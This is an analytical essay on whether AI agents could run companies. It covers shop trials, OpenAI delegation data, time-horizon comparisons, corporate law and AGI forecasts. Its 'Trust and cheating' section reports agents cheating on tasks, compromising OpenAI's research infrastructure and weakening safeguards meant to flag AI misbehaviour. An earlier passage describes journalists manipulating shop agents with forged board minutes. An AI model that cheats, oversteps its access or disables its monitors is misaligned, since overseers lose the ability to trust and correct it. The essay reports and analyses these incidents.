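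Anthropic also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive. Seymour cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. A supervisor built on the same kind of model as its subordinate is likely to have the same weaknesses, in this case a tendency to please whoever is asking.

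Journalists at The Wall Street Journal tested the system harder when Andon Labs put a machine in their newsroom. They talked the agent into giving away most of its stock, including a PlayStation 5. After Seymour Cash took charge, a reporter produced forged board minutes suspending Seymour's powers, and the agents accepted them. The machine lost hundreds of dollars.

The newsroom trial exposed a weakness that would be serious in an executive, who must know whose instructions count. A simulator could have tested for forged minutes only if its designers had thought of them. However, the journalists were trying to break the machine and had a story to gain from it, whereas most customers of an ordinary shop only want to buy a drink. Nobody tested a human manager against the same pranksters for comparison.

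Andon Labs gave its agents managerial authority over people in 2026. In April it opened a shop in San Francisco on a three-year lease and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna chose the stock and opening hours, advertised for staff, interviewed candidates by telephone and hired two people. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so their livelihoods don't depend on Luna's judgement.

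Another of the company's agents, Mona, manages a café in Stockholm where people make the coffee. In the café's first weeks, the Associated Press reported that it had taken in about $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a starting budget of about $21,000, much of which had been spent on setting up. Mona had ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and tinned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish on the menu. One barista thought that workers like him were safe but middle managers should worry.

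The successive trials suggest progress. The agent of 2025 could not price a soft drink sensibly, while those of 2026 could open a business and recruit staff. The trials do not show how fast agents are improving, because each one changed the model, the tools and the business at once. Andon Labs and Anthropic also choose which trials to run and what to publish, and both gain from attention. This does not obviously bias them towards showing success, since the failures have brought them at least as much publicity.

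### What OpenAI delegates to its agents

No large company has reported handing its whole business to an AI, but AI companies are handing a growing share of their own research to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. The median researcher was then using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices. This had risen to $2,400 by October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

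Researchers value AI coding agents. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best agents, though the question was hypothetical.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to work on, through design, building, running and analysis, to communicating results. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring training runs have grown since. High-level planning remained a minimal share. People set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that in November OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development. Agents therefore do a great deal of the work at OpenAI but make few of the decisions,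 even though the company has every reason to automate its own management.

OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge, from records of the agents' work, whether each task succeeded, and groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. The September analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. That is sensible for counting successes, but it probably removes many of the tasks that call for judgement.

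In November, OpenAI published new estimates of how often agents finish a task without human help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the rise does not measure capability alone. The type of task matters as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. A team that delegated more monitoring would raise its average success rate even if its agents stayed the same.

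The count also treats a task as a failure if a human intervened even once, whether or not the task was completed successfully. In the September data, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A manager would be unlikely to call an employee's project a failure because the employee had asked one question.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

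Ramez Naam compared company data of this kind with the time horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks. He calculated his benchmark figures by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a horizon on METR's scale. For the models that OpenAI and Google were using, Naam found that the converted 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long as the two companies' internal horizons, respectively.

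His other figures can be used to convert the ratios into minutes. He reconstructs a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, and the converted horizons for the models in use are between six and seven hours.

OpenAI's table allows a rough check. Two success rates are enough to fix METR's curve. Treating the bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric midpoints) gives these horizons:

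| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12 minutes, which suggests that his result did not come from an odd choice of method. The 16-minute figure could be far off, though, because it depends on extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table.

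The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is within the range of METR's estimates, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Naam likewise found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations had predicted. Agents are succeeding at more of the long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones. This makes it hard to delegate authority to them, because Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out that real work often requires success rates of 95% or more. The October curve reaches 95% only for tasks of about a minute and a half.

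### Whether the comparison is fair

METR's hours measure how long a task takes someone new to the code. In September, OpenAI described its own measure only as the time a human would take, and that human could be one of its researchers, who already knows the code. If so, the 33-fold gap shrinks to between two-fold and seven-fold, because METR found that newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders.

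Some requests also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. A researcher may ask for something impossible, or describe a task so badly that nobody could do it. Naam answers this objection and two others, which are doubts about using the Epoch index and the suggestion that Anthropic is far ahead of the other companies. If nobody could have completed 15% of the requests in OpenAI's October data, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 34 minutes instead of 16, which is a large correction but nowhere near enough to close the gap. People also struggle to meet an 80% standard, since those METR paid succeeded in only about half of their attempts at its longer tasks.

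A horizon of ten or twenty minutes is also unstable because it lies in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. A small difference in ability can therefore change the horizon several-fold, so a ratio of 33 may overstate how much worse the agents are at office work. Errors in the human completion times are a weaker explanation for the ratio, because the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered would change horizons by only a factor of 2.3.

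Ten months before Naam wrote, METR had conceded that horizons vary enormously between fields. One example in its January note was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Naam accepts that METR understands the problem and is working on it. He objects to how forecasters use its chart, and on that he has a good case. A 26.7-hour horizon at 80% success is inferred from an index, since METR itself measured little more than an hour for Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

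Google's evidence is consistent with Naam's argument. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and reports that people remain involved, although AI is automating some components. METR found that the pace had doubled at Anthropic, so the companies may really differ. They also have different interests. A company that wants investors may prefer to report rapid automation, and one that wants fewer restrictions may prefer to report that people are still in control.

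Naam's comparison therefore weakens the carry-over premise more than the growth premise. An hour on a benchmark corresponds to much less than an hour of office work, by a factor that nobody has measured precisely and that depends on the reliability an employer needs. The extrapolation to a working year allowed for a field in which AI is 100 times weaker than at software. Yet these gaps of up to 41 times appeared at AI companies, in research that is largely software work.

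### Whether organisations will set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than progress in capabilities will. On their argument, this limit would remain even if models became capable of executive work. They take AI's potential seriously and expect models to keep improving quickly. But they criticise many people in the industry for assuming that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and many of the industry's opponents for treating existing institutions as fixed.

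Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and risks to patients, so faster discovery would lengthen the queue of drugs awaiting trial. They start their analysis from this bottleneck and then ask whether the trials themselves could be quicker, for instance by testing drugs partly in computer models.

The argument builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that compares AI to electricity and the internet. Early electric factories often kept the steam-age layout, with one large engine driving every machine through a central shaft. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. A company that adds an AI to its existing committees may similarly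 have to reorganise before it sees big gains.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is as capable as the benchmarks suggest. They see a "growing chasm" between results on verifiable tasks and results on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading agents.

The best reply is that not every organisation has to change. A new company can build itself around AI from its first day, with no department heads to persuade, and take customers from slower firms. Replacing a chief executive also takes only one appointment, unlike retraining a workforce. Uptake of agents has been fast. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of people outside software development who use Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, rose 189-fold among organisational customers between August 2025 and the time of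 the report. In May 2026, more than 70% of users gave it a task that would have taken a person over an hour.

These figures begin from a low base, and OpenAI sells the product. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), covering a report by OpenAI and three universities, says that only about 17% of active users at outside organisations used Codex. A person who asks an agent to do an hour's work can also still reject the result. So there is good evidence that organisations are rapidly adopting AI as a tool, but almost none that they are giving it authority.

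Competition from new firms could still drive AI adoption faster than Kapoor and colleagues expect, starting in businesses with little regulation and little need for trust. But even a new firm needs a bank, suppliers and a legal form, and each of these requires a person to take responsibility.

### Why a director must be human

Several companies have announced an AI director. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, said that a program called Vital had joined its board. Vital analysed data about biotechnology companies. It had no legal standing as a director, and the firm later described it as an observer. In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced that an AI system called SKAI would have a vote on its board. SKAI votes alongside several human directors, so it can't decide anything unless some of them agree with it.

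Company law in three important jurisdictions would not let an AI fill such a seat:

- **United Kingdom:** The Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person, which means a human being. Another company can hold a further seat, but an AI can't, because it is not a legal person of any kind.
- **Delaware:** The General Corporation Law of this state, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every member of the board to be a natural person.
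- **Germany:** The Stock Corporation Act admits only natural persons with full legal capacity to the management board, which runs the company from day to day.

For AI executives, the German rule is the strictest because it covers the people who do a chief executive's work. The Delaware rule covers the board, which in a large company meets a few times a year and leaves its officers to run the business. A Delaware board could follow an AI's recommendations on nearly everything, as long as people held the offices and signed the documents.

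But the board would still have to pay attention. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria in products of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell killed three people. Shareholders sued the directors, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. Directors who left such matters to an AI without checking it would face the same kind of claim. The statute protects directors who rely in good faith on their officers or on a carefully chosen expert. But it describes the expert as a "person", so it is unclear how far it would protect a director who relied on a model.

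Courts have tended to reject companies' attempts to blame their software. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

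These rules allow an AI to make decisions but not to be held responsible for them. A legislature could change the rule about directors with one amendment, but that would not make an AI accountable. Owners and creditors can sue a bad director, and a court can disqualify or imprison one. An AI has no money, reputation or liberty to lose, so somebody else would have to bear these penalties.

### The taxi company that runs itself

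A group of companies could get around some of this by setting up subsidiaries with very limited jobs. Armour and Eidenmüller's example was a company that owns one self-driving taxi. The program would accept passengers, set fares, pay for charging and book repairs. Britain would require a registered human director, but one person could be a director of hundreds of such companies and do very little in any of them.

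The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that some American companies could operate without any people. A founder would create a limited liability company, write an agreement that binds it to carry out a program's decisions, and then resign as its last member. Lawyers dispute whether this would work, because many state laws dissolve a company that has no members.

The greater difficulty comes when the taxi hits someone. The subsidiary is liable first, and it may own little except the damaged car. If the injuries cost $3 million, the insurance pays $1 million and the subsidiary has $50,000, the victim is almost $2 million short. The parent company loses only what it invested, so it has less reason to pay for safer software than if it owned the taxi directly.

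This problem is much older than self-driving cars. A New York taxi injured a man named Walkovszky, whose lawsuit described ten companies under one owner, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. In 1966 the state's highest court held that underfunding the companies did not by itself make the owner personally liable.

A victim today could instead sue the parent company, which may be liable for its own negligence if it designed or supervised the operation badly. In a 2019 case about pollution from a Zambian copper mine, the UK Supreme Court accepted that a parent that takes over or supervises an activity can owe a duty of care to the people the activity harms. The maker of the program may also be liable. A revised European Union directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries and property damage caused by defects in products that reach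 the market after 9 December 2026. Legislators could also require more insurance or make the parent pay in every case.

Under rules of that kind, a self-running taxi company is conceivable well before a self-running airline. An insurer can estimate the cost of taxi accidents from records of many similar journeys, but it has no such records for mergers decided on by an AI. The lack of data that Armour and Eidenmüller saw as an obstacle to machine learning therefore also makes the risk hard to price.

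### Trust and cheating

A firm's owners also have to believe that an AI will pursue the goals they gave it even when no one is watching. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. The rates across its 25 scenarios were as follows:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
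| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

An executive makes many decisions, so even the low rates matter. If every situation carried the same independent risk, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 situations, and one that cheats 4.1% of the time would have a 98% chance. Safety tests use situations chosen because a model might cheat in them, so these figures don't predict how often it would cheat in an ordinary working week. Human managers also cheat, and it is hard to say whether Astra is less trustworthy than the people it would replace without knowing their rate in the same scenarios. Rates vary widely between models, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

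Incidents inside AI companies are better evidence of what happens when agents have access to real systems. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service in which it trains agents after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions, and it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. The second incident is more worrying for a company's owners, because an executive that can weaken the checks on its own conduct is dangerous even if it rarely does so. Companies have auditors who don't report to the chief executive for the same reason.

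OpenAI could withdraw its agents' access within a day because people still ran the rest of the company and knew how to work without the agents. A firm that had let an AI make its decisions for several years would find that harder, since the managers who could take over might have left or be out of practice at making decisions.

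## Forecasts and surveys of experts

No large company has put an AI in charge. Forecasts made in 2026 of when very capable AI will arrive range from 2027 to well after 2050, partly because the forecasters are predicting different things.

### One laboratory's researchers or every office job

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people whose predictions were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covers a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The respondents included 264 experts and superforecasters who had also taken part in the first round the previous summer.

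The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they would expect this if it did happen. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and the year 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 80% and 2047.

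Those dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including it gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and puts even odds in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because medians taken from different people do not combine exactly.)

Running a company is a non-physical occupation, so this is the large forecast closest to the question about executives, though the match is loose. The milestone requires AI to master every such occupation, so AI could be running firms years before the milestone is reached. But the milestone could also be reached before AI can do all of an executive's work, because the definition leaves out a tenth of the tasks in each job, and that tenth could include all of an executive's few decisions about mergers and strategy.

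The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, focuses on a narrower milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define this milestone as reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them think this will probably happen in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The earliest date from their simpler methods is July 2027, which comes from extending the recent trend in models' research taste, and the latest is mid-2028, which comes from extending the speed-up that staff report from AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

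*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's August 2026 survey, 91% of responding staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. This question is narrower still, because it concerns a single achievement. One brilliant result in chemistry would be enough, and it would be weak evidence that the same system could manage a chemistry department.

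### Where the spread comes from

The forecasts from the panel and the AI Futures Project are comparable on the broad milestone of all white-collar work. The panel gives it about a 20% chance by 2039, while Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project give it 35% to 65% before 2028. Their version is stricter, because the AI has to beat top experts at virtually everything, so the difference in milestones can't explain the gap. The panel's additional requirements, that the AI meet a cost condition and that a majority of panellists agree, might account for a few years of it.

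The timing of the forecasts explains a little more of the gap between them, which is about three decades. The panel answered about six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which influenced Lifland and colleagues more than any other single source. But in August, before that assessment, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project already gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and the assessment moved his date by only about a year.

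Much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about how quickly skill at programming and research will carry over to other work. Experts on the panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030 and to reach AGI by 2050. For superforecasters the two dates were 2028 and 2047. Both groups evidently expect AI to take many years to get from a day's programming to every office job, although some of those years would go on further progress in programming. The most optimistic forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to be able to do all white-collar work within a year of becoming superhuman at research, because automated researchers would speed up the remaining progress.

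Even within software, the AI Futures Project has had trouble using AI's performance on tasks to predict when it could do a job. Its original model used METR's time horizons to predict when AI companies would rather lose their human programmers than their AI. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called it a huge weakness in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. They added two other measures, the speed-up that AI gives programmers and the revenue of AI companies. If time horizons on programming tasks can't show when AI could do a programmer's job, using them to predict when it could do a chief executive's is guesswork.

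Cotra suggests that the conversion might be easier than it looks, because a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller jobs, whereas an hour of debugging can't usefully be divided among several people. If an AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some copies could spend the week dividing up the work while others carried it out, and the team might make progress on a project of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project also rely on a shared, unwritten sense of the whole. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Dividing up work is a manager's job, so on her argument, whether AI can do long projects depends on whether it can manage.

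Both groups in Anthropic's survey were asked about the same milestone, a Nobel-level discovery, so the choice of milestone doesn't explain that gap. A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults also held similar views of what AI could already do. Staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own working hours by 2030, and US workers expected 28%. These answers are harder to interpret because respondents were judging different jobs, and a programmer at Anthropic and a nurse in Ohio could both be right.

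### Surveys about managers and chief executives

Few surveys ask about managers. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked some of them to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could fully take over. Management came fourth, with 49 answers, behind computing and mathematics (91), the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). The category includes farm and restaurant managers as well as chief executives. The question was only about the order in which occupations would be automated, so the answers give no dates.

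AI researchers most often named jobs like their own, perhaps because people see the difficulties best in work they know. Chief executives seem less protective of their jobs. In a 2023 survey of more than 1,500 executives and office workers by the online education company edX, nearly half of the chief executives thought AI could replace "most" or all of their role (Fortune, 2023). In a 2025 survey by the software company Dataiku, half of chief executives believed AI could replace three or four members of their executive team for strategic planning (Fortune, 2025).

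Armour and Eidenmüller thought strategic planning was the work safest from AI. But executives who say AI can "replace" colleagues in planning may mean that it can draft options for a meeting, and neither result includes a date or a standard of success. The executives in the edX survey also can't have been reporting what they had seen, since two years later an AI agent running a small office shop was still selling metal cubes at a loss. edX sells training and Dataiku sells AI software, so both companies gain if executives worry about being left behind.

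OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a summit in New Delhi that superintelligence would do the job of chief executive better than any executive "at some point on its development curve". Business Chief's *Why Sam Altman Thinks AI Will Replace the CEO* presents his prediction as a forecast that AI could replace the CEO in "a couple of years", which is more specific than what he said about chief executives.

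A better survey, which nobody seems to have done, would give people who have run companies and people who build models the same list of decisions, such as whether to close a plant or sell a division. It would then ask when a board would do better to follow the AI than its chief executive.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Armour and Eidenmüller cited a survey of AI leaders who put general intelligence between ten and two hundred years away. This is probably the informal poll in Martin Ford's 2018 book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence*. According to the text published by Packt, 18 of Ford's interviewees guessed a year and five declined. The technologist Ray Kurzweil gave the earliest guess, 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the latest, 2200. Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* gives the average as 2099.

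A range that wide is little help in deciding what to do, but it reflected how much the field disagreed. Whether the guesses were accurate depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI arrived in September 2026, as Jensen Huang said, all 18 were too late. Otherwise, it is too early to judge them, because none of the guessed dates has arrived.

Forecasts about mathematics are easier to score. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave even odds of AI solving long-standing problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. Three years later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided the approach, so the AI may not deserve all the credit, but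 the proof still came much sooner than forecast.

In 2026, a forecast that AI will reach a milestone in 2050 can be proven wrong only if the milestone arrives early. The errors found so far in such forecasts will therefore always make the experts look too cautious. Forecasts with near dates are a fairer test because they can miss in either direction.

Most near-term forecasts also underestimated the speed of progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that results outpaced most panellists' expectations. In spring 2026, experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, up from 1.5. On 8 May, before the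 survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Cotra's forecast of the 50% horizon is harder to score. In January 2026 her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the horizon would be under about 40. Within weeks METR estimated it at about 12 hours, and in March she raised her guess to more than 100. In November METR reported up to 27 hours, which is close to her January forecast and about a quarter of her March one. But both forecasts were about METR's old tasks, which are easier for AI, so the horizon on those tasks could be well above 27 hours. Cotra had warned in March that her colleagues might struggle to write tasks long enough to measure it.

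*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, at least at first. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months. The paper also found most of the scenario's qualitative predictions on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they published an unflattering result. In July, after more data came in, they raised their estimate of the pace to 75%.

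By November the same group had erred in the other direction. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's assessment that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the scenario. Three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. The group's forecast dates have moved accordingly. Kokotajlo's median for the automation of programming went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of the year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasts that shift by a year or more in a few months are useful summaries of the latest evidence, but a firm can't plan a chief executive's succession around them.

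### Wording, selection and interest

The phrasing of a question can change experts' forecasts by more than a decade. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34 years. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so the published date of 2047 averages the two.

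Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" made an even bigger difference, as the table shows. The table includes earlier surveys that Walsh conducted or described in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017).

| Asked in | People | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people working in AI | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
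| 2017 | 200 AI experts | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2061 |
| 2017 | 548 readers of a news site | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2039 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| 2023 | 1,714 AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| 2023 | 774 AI researchers | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |

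An occupation is made up of tasks, so the last two dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap. Perhaps people who got the second question were more cautious because they had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one. If so, the carry-over problem is again part of the cause, since a job looks harder to automate than a list of its tasks. Respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

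Forecasts also depend on who answers the survey. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues approached took part, according to AI Impacts. In the 2012–13 survey, 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, and they typically gave earlier dates than the others. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three conferences and found that the conference a person attended affected every forecast. People at the conference devoted to human-level AI expected it sooner and were more certain of it, since people who choose to work on a goal tend to think it achievable.

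The same applies to Anthropic's staff, who also have a financial interest in the company's success. But financial interest alone doesn't determine the date someone predicts. dig.watch's *The Day After AGI* records that Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave AGI a 50% chance by the end of the decade. Both men run companies that benefit from excitement about AI. In Walsh's survey, experts predicted dates over twenty years later than the public did, but by 2026 insiders were the more optimistic group. A constant habit of promoting one's own field can't explain that reversal, and the experts may have seen more of the recent progress. Forecasters can also have motives other than money. Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to argue for an urgent pause in AI development, and a later date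 would weaken their case.

Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence when they all rely on the same source. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes many people revising their forecasts in response to METR's assessment. One of them, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, now expects superintelligence by 2030. If METR overestimated AI's share of the speed-up at Anthropic, as Tadepalli argues, these forecasts are all too early for the same reason.

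Surveys show what informed people believe and how quickly they change their minds. The shift towards earlier dates since 2022 is evidence that progress has surprised people who follow it closely. But surveys can't provide knowledge that none of the respondents has. Neither AI researchers nor chief executives have watched an AI run a large company for five years, though the researchers can judge how fast models are improving and the executives know what the job involves.
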